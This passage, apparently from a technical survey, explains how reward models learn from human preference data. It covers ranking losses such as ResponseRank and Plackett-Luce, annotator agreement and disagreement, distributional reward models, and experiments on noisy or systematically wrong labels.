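*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of the preference strengths. It sorts a group of comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and trains the reward model to produce score gaps in the same order. Each comparison is one item in a Plackett-Luce ranking, and the item's score is the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's. The last item is an anchor with a fixed score of 0, so a comparison needs a positive gap to rank above it.

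Suppose all annotators prefer bread answer A to D, while only a narrow majority prefer A to B. The target ranking is then A over D, A over B, anchor. If the model's gaps are 3 and 1, the probability of this ranking is

exp(3)/[exp(3) + exp(1) + 1] × exp(1)/[exp(1) + 1] = 0.84 × 0.73 = 0.62

If the gaps were reversed, 1 for A over D and 3 for A over B, the probability would be only 0.11. The ordinary pairwise loss gives the same total in both cases because it adds a separate term for each gap. When the group has only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

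Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of answers. To imitate ordinary data collection, they picked one of the four judgments at random as the label for each pair. They used the other judgments only for the strength signal. They trained each variant 30 times on different splits of the data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a newer and harder version of the benchmark.

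| Source of the strength order | RewardBench 2 (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 (±1.0) |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 (±0.9) |
| Annotator's stated strength, slight or clear | 53.2 (±1.2) |
| Response time, faster counted as stronger | 47.2 (±2.0) |
| Random order | 47.7 (±1.7) |

Agreement raised the score by 3 points. The agreement variant scored 53.1 with 70% of the training pairs, slightly above the baseline trained on all of them. The claim that the method needs about 30% fewer pairs is based on this result.

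The method uses fewer pairs but doesn't save labor, because measuring agreement took four annotations for each pair. As a result, 70% of the pairs required 2.8 times as many judgments as the baseline used. A developer could use the extra judgments to label new pairs instead. Going from half of the pairs to all of them raised the baseline's score by 6.4 points, although the score had nearly stopped rising by the end. The method therefore looks most useful when a developer has already paid several people to judge each pair, or can't easily get more prompts.

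Agreement is also an imperfect measure of how strongly each person feels. When people with strong preferences are almost evenly split, agreement is low and ResponseRank would treat the preference as weak.

Using the preference strength that annotators stated improved results by 0.6 points, a difference that could easily be chance. The gain was small partly because annotators had only two levels to choose from and picked "slight" more often. A third of the comparisons could not be matched with one of a different strength from the same annotator, so they contributed no strength information.

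Response time did no better than a random order. The researchers had expected people to decide faster when their preference was clear, and in simulations with artificial response times the method matched the baseline with 61% to 83% of the data. But in MultiPref, the correlation between an annotator's speed and the agreement on a pair was only 0.08. Time correlated much more strongly with the length of the texts, at 0.47. The recorded time also included writing justifications and answering other questions, so the result is weak evidence about response times from a form with a single click.

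Kaufmann and colleagues ran further tests to find out what caused the improvement. They gave the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss the same agreement information by replacing each all-or-nothing label with a probability, and the score rose by only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The four judgments alone were therefore not enough to produce the improvement, and the ranking loss seems to have made better use of them. On held-out MultiPref pairs, however, even a random strength order beat the baseline, by 72.2% to 70.9%. Training the baseline for two passes over the data instead of three raised its score to 74.2%. Gains on data like the training set can therefore come from less overfitting, without any information about strength.

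The researchers also varied how many comparisons they ranked together, and longer rankings worked better when the agreement scores were clean. When they shuffled half of the scores, the full-length rankings, about five comparisons each, fell below the baseline, while rankings of two held up much better. In a longer ranking, one wrong score can put a comparison in the wrong order relative to more of the others.

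Kaufmann and colleagues took RewardBench 2 into account when choosing their training settings, but they used the same settings for every variant. They didn't train a language model against the resulting rewards, so the effect on actual answers is unknown.

### Plackett-Luce against pairs

Starling, a chat model released in 2023 by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, is a well-known early example of training on long lists. Its reward model learned from rankings of seven answers to each prompt, or 21 pairs per list. The rankings came from GPT-4, not human annotators. An AI model doesn't get tired of reading, so Starling's success doesn't show whether people can rank seven answers well.

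More direct comparisons of the two losses come from simulated robots and other control tasks. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that builds ranked lists of behavior, then fits a reward either to pairs from the list or, with Plackett-Luce, to ten items at a time. In one set of results on eight tasks, the average success rate was 75% with the pairwise loss and 67% with Plackett-Luce. Theory predicts a small advantage for Plackett-Luce instead, since Zhu and colleagues proved that the full likelihood is more efficient with many rankings.

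Nearly all of that difference comes from one task, where Plackett-Luce succeeded 18% of the time and the pairwise loss 79%. On the other seven tasks, both averaged 74%, though each did much better than the other on some of them. Success rates on a single task commonly varied by 10 to 19 points between runs. The pairwise loss had the higher success rate on five of the eight tasks, in line with the paper's conclusion that pairwise training is usually better. But its results varied more between runs than those of Plackett-Luce on six of the eight, although the paper also concludes that pairwise training is more stable.

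Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, trained a simulated robot arm on three tasks with rankings from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna model. Luna ranked three, four or five images at a time by how far the arm had got with its task. The researchers fitted one reward model to these rankings with Plackett-Luce and another with rank breaking. Both methods used the same list length, number of requests and way of sampling images, so they differed mainly in the loss.

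In every task, at least one of the three Plackett-Luce list lengths roughly matched or beat the other methods, and the best Plackett-Luce setup reached an average success rate of 86%. But choosing the best of three list lengths after seeing the results favors Plackett-Luce. Either Plackett-Luce or rank breaking had the highest average among the preference-based methods in two of the three tasks, which doesn't show which of the two losses is better. Katkuri and colleagues claim only that listwise training is competitive. They also cite work by Lee, Yi and Oh, who found that rank breaking ran faster and performed better in practice on the same lists, even though their theory shows a benefit from longer rankings under Plackett-Luce.

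These results are compatible with the theory. The predicted advantage of Plackett-Luce is small, so experiments are unlikely to detect it when repeated runs differ by 10 points or more. The advantage also depends on judges following the Plackett-Luce model, and an image model acting as a judge might not.

These experiments don't settle the question for language reward models. A clean test would train with both losses on the same human rankings, keep all the answers to a prompt in the same batch for each loss, tune both equally, and repeat the training often enough to measure small differences. It would also report results for each list length.

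### Longer lists, more prompts, or only the best and worst

List length affects the amount of annotation labor more than the choice of loss does, but the experiments above don't compare list lengths at equal labor. Katkuri and colleagues held the number of requests fixed, so longer lists also showed the model more images. Kaufmann and colleagues varied the number of comparisons in each ranking, but their annotators still read two answers at a time.

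An annotator with time to read 90 answers could rank ten lists of nine or compare 45 pairs. If all the answers are equally good and the annotator ranks nine as reliably as two, the ten lists are worth about 108 separate comparisons after rank breaking. But the lists cover only ten prompts, compared with 45 for the pairs. A reward model has to score answers to prompts it has never seen, and 45 varied prompts may teach it more than a precise ordering on ten. Because the pairs require reading 35 more prompts, and sorting nine answers takes longer than just reading them, a fair experiment would have to match annotation time rather than the number of answers.

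Another way to save effort is to ask only for the best answer, or for the best and the worst. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) proves that, under Plackett-Luce, seeing only the winner of each set gives no faster a learning rate than comparing pairs, however large the set. Asking for the worst answer as well helps considerably. The same kind of variance calculation as for full rankings gives the following values for one list of equally good answers.

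| Answers in the list | Best only | Best and worst | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 comparisons | 3.6 comparisons | 3.8 comparisons |
| 9 | 1.8 comparisons | 8.5 comparisons | 12.3 comparisons |

With four answers, choosing the best and the worst settles five of the six pairs, leaving only the middle two unordered. Stopping there would save the annotator little work and lose little information. With nine answers, choosing the best and the worst settles only 15 of the 36 pairs but provides about 70% of the value of the full ranking. The annotator can skip sorting the seven answers in between, where the differences are probably smallest and mistakes most likely.

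The high value of identifying the worst answer depends on the Plackett-Luce assumption that annotators choose from the top down. Under that assumption, an answer still left after eight rounds has lost eight times. If people spot the worst answer first, perhaps because it contains an obvious error, the calculation no longer applies. Even a reliable choice of the worst answer may mostly teach the reward model to recognize obvious errors. Improving a policy that already avoids them requires a reward model that can tell good answers from slightly better ones, and the full ranking has more of those comparisons.

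## How often annotators disagree, and why

When two of InstructGPT's contractors compared the same answers, they agreed on the better one about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. Some later datasets include several people's judgments of each pair, and researchers have used them to study which answers people disagree about.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of comparisons on which two people choose the same answer. Suppose a share p of a large group prefers A to B, and everyone has to choose. Two members drawn at random then agree with probability

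p² + (1 − p)²

The agreement rate between annotators is 100% when they all prefer the same answer and 50% when they split evenly. For forced choices, 50% is the lowest possible rate, whether annotators choose at random or have firm, opposite preferences. If they can also call a tie, the minimum is 33%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

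A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. With a chance level of 50%, agreement of 73% gives a kappa of 0.46. When annotators also say how strong their preference is, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the squared distance between the two labels. On a five-step scale from "A much better" to "B much better", annotators at opposite ends are four steps apart, so their disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-step disagreement. A weighted kappa of 0.3 means that the average squared distance is 30% smaller than if researchers had paired the labels at random.

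None of these figures shows how disagreement is spread over the pairs. Annotators would agree 72.6% of the time if every pair split them 84 to 16, but also if they were unanimous on 45% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. A reward model that always scored the majority's preferred answer higher would match 84% of individual choices in the first case and 73% in the second. A reward model with an accuracy in the seventies may therefore be close to the best possible.

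### InstructGPT's contractors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports an agreement rate of 72.6% (±1.5) among the contractors who produced the training data and 77.3% (±1.3) among a separate group that took no screening test. It also cites a rate of 73% (±4) from the project by Stiennon and colleagues, in which the researchers themselves did the judging and only compared summaries. More training for annotators would therefore probably not remove most of the disagreement.

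OpenAI also tested whether a reward model trained on some contractors could predict the choices of others. It divided the contractors into five groups, trained on the rankings from four, and tested on the fifth. It repeated this for each group, with three training runs each time. The reward models predicted 72.4% (±0.4) of the choices made by the training groups and 69.6% (±0.9) of those made by the held-out group. The models predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor's choice would have.

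The small drop of 2.8 points means that the reward models mostly learned what the groups had in common. Individual contractors may still have wanted different things. If 60% of every group liked short answers and 40% liked long ones, a model trained on four groups would do as well on the fifth as on those four. The contractors had all passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions, so this result can't show how well the reward models would predict the preferences of people recruited in some other way.

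### Divisive pairs in two public datasets

Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one annotator, so the training data can't show which answers people disagreed about. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs with three to five). MultiPref's annotators had marked each preference as significant or slight. For HelpSteer2, the researchers converted helpfulness ratings into preferences, counting a difference of one point as slight and two or more as significant. They also restored the high-disagreement examples that the public version of HelpSteer2 had left out.

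They called a pair diverging if the annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless everyone had given only ties or slight preferences.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with significant preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

A 39% share of diverging pairs is compatible with the 73% agreement among OpenAI's contractors. If four people each chose the majority's answer 84% of the time, they would be unanimous on only about half of the pairs. Adding judges makes a split more likely even when nobody's preferences change, so the share of diverging pairs means little without the number of judges. The methods for collecting preferences also differed between the two datasets, which makes it hard to say whose annotators disagreed more.

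### What the annotators disagreed about

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the authors then assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to about 160.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
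| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One prompt was a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Another was an instruction to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program. In one answer, the model introduced itself as a server, while in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. An annotator could reasonably prefer either answer.

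The researchers conclude that style and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. The "errors" in their list are mistakes in the answers, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. The list has no category for careless reading or misclicks, because nobody could detect those by reading the answers. If a careless annotator caused a split over the necklace question, the researchers would still have seen a long answer and a short one, and could have recorded length as the cause.

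The three authors also assigned causes only to diverging pairs. Two answers to the same prompt often differ in length or format, even when annotators agree which is better. Unless length differs less often in the agreed pairs, the 38% is weak evidence that length divides people. The three authors agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of just under 0.6), and with 50 pairs a figure near 40% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Comparing the assigned causes with the justifications MultiPref's annotators wrote for their choices would be a better test.

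*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) compares annotators' reading behavior with how often they agreed. Annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to re-read, while those who disagreed were more likely to go back and forth between the two answers at least twice. Careful reading may produce agreement, but the back-and-forth could simply be a sign that the answers were close in quality, which would make annotators both hesitate and disagree. Annotators also picked reasons from a list, such as accuracy or concision, and the link between sharing a reason and agreeing was just short of statistical significance.

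### How reward models score divisive pairs

If annotators are divided between two answers, a reward model should ideally give them similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this with reward models built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They trained some on one combined label per pair and others on every annotator's label, and tested them all on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined helpfulness scores, had the following average gaps between the two answers' scores.

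| Type of pair | Average gap between the two scores |
|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a preference | 1.57 |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| All diverging pairs | 1.22 |
| Annotators agreed on a tie | 0.86 |

The researchers conclude that reward models score diverging pairs much like agreed ones. That is a little too strong for this model, because the average gap between the two answers' scores is halfway between the averages for agreed ties and agreed preferences when annotators diverge. But the gap was larger when annotators felt strongly on both sides than for diverging pairs in general, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to how much people disagree.

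Training on every label instead of the majority label made the Bradley-Terry models less confident about everything. On MultiPref, the average probability they gave to the answer they scored higher fell from 79% to 67% on agreed preferences, and from 66% to 58% on agreed ties. The change didn't help them pick out the divisive pairs. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen divisive pair looks more divisive, based on its score gap, than a randomly chosen other pair. Guessing gives 0.5. The Bradley-Terry models scored 0.46 with majority labels and 0.44 with all labels on MultiPref, and 0.48 and 0.49 on HelpSteer2. Two much larger public reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40.

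Part of the problem is that one number per answer can't express the difference between a divided group and an indifferent one.

### Reward models that predict a spread

Distributional reward models give each answer a range of possible rewards, which represents how differently people might judge it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two versions. One predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and the other predicts a probability for each of several fixed reward levels. In the mean-and-variance version, the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is

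Φ[(μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve is below x. Training maximizes the probability of the recorded choices, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The spread is meant to capture variation between annotators or instructions, so it should remain even with unlimited data.

A single pair can't determine the spread. A difference in means of 0.5 with a combined spread of 0.5 gives the same 84% as a difference of 2 with a combined spread of 2. The network has to infer the spread from how similar answers compare with many others.

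Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on data from Anthropic. Some annotators had compared answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and the combined data didn't show which instruction applied. The researchers calculated the share of the total variation in reward that came from differences between the answers' means. The rest came from the spread around each mean. In the mean-and-variance version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data. It fell to 0.53 for the combined data, so the model's reward estimates reflected the conflict between the two instructions.

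Researchers tested whether the reward model scored harmful answers above safe ones on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A cautious developer can score each answer by the first percentile of its score distribution instead of the mean, which penalizes answers that some judges would strongly dislike.

| Reward model trained on the combined data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
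|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, using the first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed levels, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed levels, using the first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes entirely from the cautious scoring, since the distributional models did worse than the ordinary one when the researchers scored answers by the mean. Caution makes sense when annotators disagree about harm, but if they disagree about length or humor, the same rule would steer a policy toward answers that nobody strongly dislikes but that may not particularly please anyone.

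Zhang and colleagues dropped the mean-and-variance version's assumption that a person's judgments of the two answers are independent, because someone who likes an answer will usually like a similar one too. They also used ties and preference strength. A reward difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The model learns to match the percentage of annotators who gave each label. If A's mean reward is 1 point above B's and the two judgments are independent, the predicted labels depend heavily on the spread of the rewards.

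| Label | Each σ = 0.3 | Each σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 12% | 36% |
| A slightly better | 76% | 28% |
| Tie | 12% | 22% |
| B slightly better | under 1% | 11% |
| B significantly better | under 1% | 4% |

On MultiPref, this model predicted annotators' choices as accurately as Bradley-Terry did (66%) and raised the AUROC for finding divisive pairs from 0.46 to 0.62. On HelpSteer2, the best result was 0.65, from a model that predicts how likely each of the five helpfulness scores is. These are real gains, but a model with an AUROC of 0.62 still ranks a non-divisive pair above a divisive one 38% of the time. It could help a developer choose which pairs to send to more annotators, but it is much too unreliable to decide what to do with any single pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues' original loss, which ignores ties and preference strength, reached 0.55 on MultiPref and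 predicted only 53% of choices, so using those labels seems to matter as much as modeling a spread.

### Asking the same person twice

Annotators may disagree partly because each person's own judgments vary. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%), with a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. The figure was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons this difference could be due to chance.

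These people were judging answers to their own questions, so they didn't have to guess what a customer wanted. If a person picks one answer in a pair 80% of the time, two of their judgments of that pair will match 68% of the time, and so will the judgments of two different people who each pick that answer 80% of the time. The 73% agreement among OpenAI's contractors could therefore arise even if they all wanted the same things, but the tasks are too different to say that it did.

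In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some recorded choices reflect no preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. In PRISM, a dataset of scored chatbot answers, one person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to having no real opinion and 14 to opinions formed on the spot. Because they selected these cases for being inconsistent, the counts don't show how common inconsistency is. They also found that all the inconsistencies on generic content reflected missing opinions, but this is close to true by definition because they used the content to tell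 the two causes apart.

PluriHarms provides a better estimate. In that study, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and three pairs of prompts had the same meaning in different words. A person's two ratings of a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to one wording of a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. But these ratings cover only a few prompts, and people may be more consistent when they compare two answers side by side.

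Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Removing these annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The researchers take this as evidence that inconsistency is not random error that cancels out. Another explanation is that people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to vary. In that case, selecting annotators for consistency would also favor stricter ones.

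### Cycles in one person's choices

A ranking cannot show cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, so developers can look for them only by having annotators compare each pair separately.

Most measured rates of cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, come from language models acting as judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of the cases tested for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. A judge who chose at random would produce a cycle in 25% of triples. A judge with a consistent ranking who picked the higher-ranked answer in each pair 80% of the time would produce one in 16%. Occasional departures from a consistent ranking could therefore produce rates like those in the study.

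*ELSPR* (2025) suggests two reasons for cycles in language models' judgments, using people as an analogy. The differences between answers may be too small to notice, or each answer may be best in a different respect, such as rigor or vividness. A judge who changes criteria between comparisons can produce a cycle even though each criterion gives a clear order. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) similarly argues that language models' own choices can look cyclic when pooled, even if each choice follows one of several coherent orders. If an annotator's cycle reappears when the developer repeats all three comparisons, shifting criteria are a better explanation than random slips.

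### Annotators' backgrounds

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that contractors' beliefs, culture and personal history may affect their judgments. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which judgments of offensive language varied with people's identity and background. Their own study sorts disagreements by features of the answers rather than by who judged them. The HelpSteer2 annotators all lived in the United States, so that dataset can't be used to compare annotators in different countries.

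Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in how consistent annotators were, so a developer can't get steadier judgments just by hiring from a particular group. Groups may still want different things, since two groups can be equally consistent and prefer opposite answers. Consistency checks would also miss annotators who interpret an instruction differently. If one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each will be consistent when asked to judge the same answers again. Rewriting the instruction may then help more than modeling their disagreement.

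### Averaging disagreement away or keeping it

Many developers treat disagreement as *label noise*, meaning recorded preferences that the annotator would change on careful reflection. They take majority votes, drop disputed pairs or correct the labels. The pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for example, corrects or gives less weight to preferences that form cycles and contradict a trusted reward model.

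Voting works well when annotators are trying to identify the same thing. If each picks the better answer 84% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three is right 93% of the time and the majority of five 97%. But suppose 60% of people like short answers and 40% like long ones. A majority vote among 101 of them favors the short answer 98% of the time. Adding votes makes the label more certain, but it is still wrong for the 40% who like long answers.

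More annotators would outvote someone who wrongly put D first in the bread example, misread a prompt, or clicked the wrong answer by accident. Preferring the long explanation B to the short A is a matter of taste, and a developer who wants to serve different users should keep a record of that disagreement. When a prompt is ambiguous, annotators are guessing what the customer meant. Neither a vote nor a record of the disagreement can settle that, but the chatbot could ask the customer.

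Benchmark results seem to support both removing disputed pairs and using the amount of disagreement as information. Wang and colleagues got a lower RewardBench score when they kept HelpSteer2 pairs with wide disagreement, while Kaufmann and colleagues got a higher RewardBench 2 score when they used MultiPref's agreement rates. These findings are compatible because both benchmarks test whether a reward model prefers an answer already designated as better. For that purpose, a disputed pair can be unhelpful as a label even if the amount of disagreement is useful. Neither benchmark measures how well a reward model captures differences in what people want.

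Researchers also can't tell from people's choices alone which feature of an answer divided them. Longer answers tend to have more detail, more headings and more chances to contain a mistake. To isolate length, researchers would have to write the same content at two lengths and have several people judge the pair, each more than once. MultiPref has four people's judgments of each pair, and the three-day retest has two judgments from each person, but neither has both. Researchers therefore can't use either one to measure how much disagreement comes from different tastes and how much from individuals judging inconsistently.

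## Experiments with wrong labels

Errors in recorded preferences can be random or systematic. Clicking the wrong button is a random error because it favors no particular kind of answer. Someone in a hurry may keep picking whichever answer looks more thorough, which is a systematic error. With enough data, a reward model can average out random errors, but it learns systematic errors as if they were preferences.

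### Random slips shrink the gaps

Suppose a share p of careful annotators would prefer A to B, and slips reverse each recorded choice with probability e. The record shows A winning when someone prefers A and doesn't slip, or prefers B and does:

recorded share = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

If A's true reward is 2 points higher than B's, the probability of preferring A is 88%. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the recorded share preferring A falls to 73%, and the Bradley-Terry model fits a gap of about 0.99, half the true one. Large gaps shrink by a bigger factor than small ones.

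| True gap | Fitted gap, e = 0.1 | Fitted gap, e = 0.2 | Fitted gap, e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.39 |

Wrong labels don't change the order of the answers as long as the slip rate e, the probability that a judgment is reversed, is below one half. If each answer has its own reward and annotators compare all pairs equally often, a Borda score of b becomes (1 − 2e)b + e, which is still higher for better answers. But the number of judgments needed to tell which of two closely matched answers is better grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 2.8 at a slip rate of 20%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%.

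Smaller score gaps also act like a heavier KL penalty, because the trained policy depends on the score divided by β. If the gaps have halved, a developer can roughly compensate by halving β.

### Errors that favor one kind of answer

In the bread example, 73% of careful annotators would prefer the short answer A to the long answer B. Suppose that 40% of those who would prefer A are in a hurry and choose B because it looks more thorough, and that nobody errs in the other direction. A's recorded share drops to 44%, and B gets the higher reward. These errors make 29% of the labels wrong. If random errors had affected the same share, A would still have won 60% of the comparisons. Collecting more data of the same kind only gives the reward model stronger evidence for the wrong order.

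Systematic errors can also come from software. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People found the bug only by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

### One mistake in a ranking

When an annotator ranks the best of nine answers last, this produces eight wrong pairs, and the best answer loses in all of them. Eight independent errors would be spread across all the pairs in the ranking, so on average the best answer would lose fewer than two of its eight comparisons and still win most of them.

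How much a mistake increases the loss depends on its place in the list and on which loss is used. With the earlier scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for the four bread answers, different mistakes raise the loss above that of the correct ranking by the following amounts.

| Mistake | Recorded ranking | Wrong pairs | Added to Plackett-Luce loss | Added to summed pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top two swapped | B, A, C, D | 1 | 0.76 | 1.0 |
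| Bottom two swapped | A, B, D, C | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Worst answer put first | D, A, B, C | 3 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Best answer put last | B, C, D, A | 3 | 5.5 | 6.0 |

The two losses differ most when a bad answer is ranked first. Under Plackett-Luce, ranking D first is only one surprising choice, because the other answers follow in the right order. Training therefore pushes D's score up with strength 0.97, compared with 2.56 under rank breaking. When A is ranked last, the annotator has passed over it three times, and the two losses respond about equally strongly. Plackett-Luce should therefore be harmed less when annotators fall for a confident false answer such as D. Experiments that inject noise usually reverse individual pairs, so they don't test this.

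### What reversed labels do to accuracy

In a typical noise experiment, researchers reverse a known share of the training labels at random, train on the altered data, and test on unaltered labels. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, did this with four datasets and four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels reversed, the reward models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy.

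Measuring accuracy as a share of the model's best makes the results look better than they are. If the best accuracy is 70%, guessing between two answers would keep 71% of it, because guessing is right half the time. Shen and colleagues also found that the predicted probabilities moved toward 50% as noise increased, as the formula implies. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it can stay high while the gaps between scores shrink.

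Wu measured the gaps directly on about 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic. For an 86-million-parameter model, the average gap halved when 16% of labels were wrong, and for a 2-billion-parameter model, it halved at 33%. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points when 10% of labels were reversed and by 4.5 points when 30% were. But with 30% reversed, it ordered a fifth of the test pairs differently from the same model trained on the original labels. These figures imply that about 12% of pairs went from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right, and the fall in accuracy reflects only the difference between the two.

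Wu also used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers, then scored the picks with the reward model trained on the original labels. This method favors models similar to that one. The model trained with half the labels reversed picked answers that were no better than random ones, although its own scores for its picks kept rising with the number of answers.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, studied how wrong labels affect a trained policy. An 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied the "true" preferences, and the researchers corrupted between 5% and 50% of them. They then trained a smaller model on the pairs, without a second reward model, and measured how often its answers beat the starting model's. Below 30% noise, each extra 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points.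 Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise but did harm at 50%. The amount of data needed grows rapidly with noise, which would produce this kind of acceleration.

Random and systematic errors at the same rate have very different effects. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports the accuracy of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, also trained directly on pairs, after random reversals and after reversals that depended on the answers' length.

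| Labels reversed | Random | Dependent on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Ten percent of length-dependent errors did more damage than 40% of random ones. (Accuracy then rises slightly between 10% and 20%, so small differences in this table mean little.)

It is less clear whether errors on close pairs are especially harmful. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the reward model learned almost nothing, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did it little harm. Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between random noise and noise concentrated on close pairs. The results may differ because Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, which consistently taught the model the wrong order, whereas in Gao and colleagues' experiment the labels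 of the closest pairs became random.

Mistakes about how strong a preference is seem to matter much less than mistakes about its direction. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 84.3% on RewardBench with intact labels. Shifting labels along the strength scale gave scores between 80.8% and 84.6%. Replacing half of the labels with random ones lowered the score to 75.7%, even though some random labels are right by chance.

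### Label smoothing and corrected losses

Label smoothing is the simplest change to the loss. Instead of training the model to predict the recorded choice with 100% probability, the developer sets a target of 1 − α:

loss = −(1 − α) log P − α log(1 − P)

where P is the predicted probability of the recorded choice. This stops the gap from growing without limit. But on average it is the same loss the developer would get by reversing each label with probability α, so it cannot undo the effect of slips. With e = 0.2 and α = 0.2, a true gap of 2 shrinks to 0.99 and then to 0.56.

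A noise-corrected loss works in the opposite direction. The developer assumes a slip rate e, converts the model's probability P of a preference into the probability that it is recorded after slips, (1 − 2e)P + e, and fits that to the labels. If the assumed rate is right, the fitted gap returns to 2. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss of this form. The loss responds much less to labels that the model considers very unlikely.

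| Preferred answer's score minus the other's | Push, plain loss | Push, corrected for e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.12 |

The researchers trained reward models on dialogue and summarization data with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels reversed, and used each model to pick the best of 20 answers. GPT-5 then compared the chosen answer with the starting model's ordinary answer. The win rates below are averages over both datasets and all three noise levels.

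| Loss | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Qwen 3, 1.7 billion parameters |
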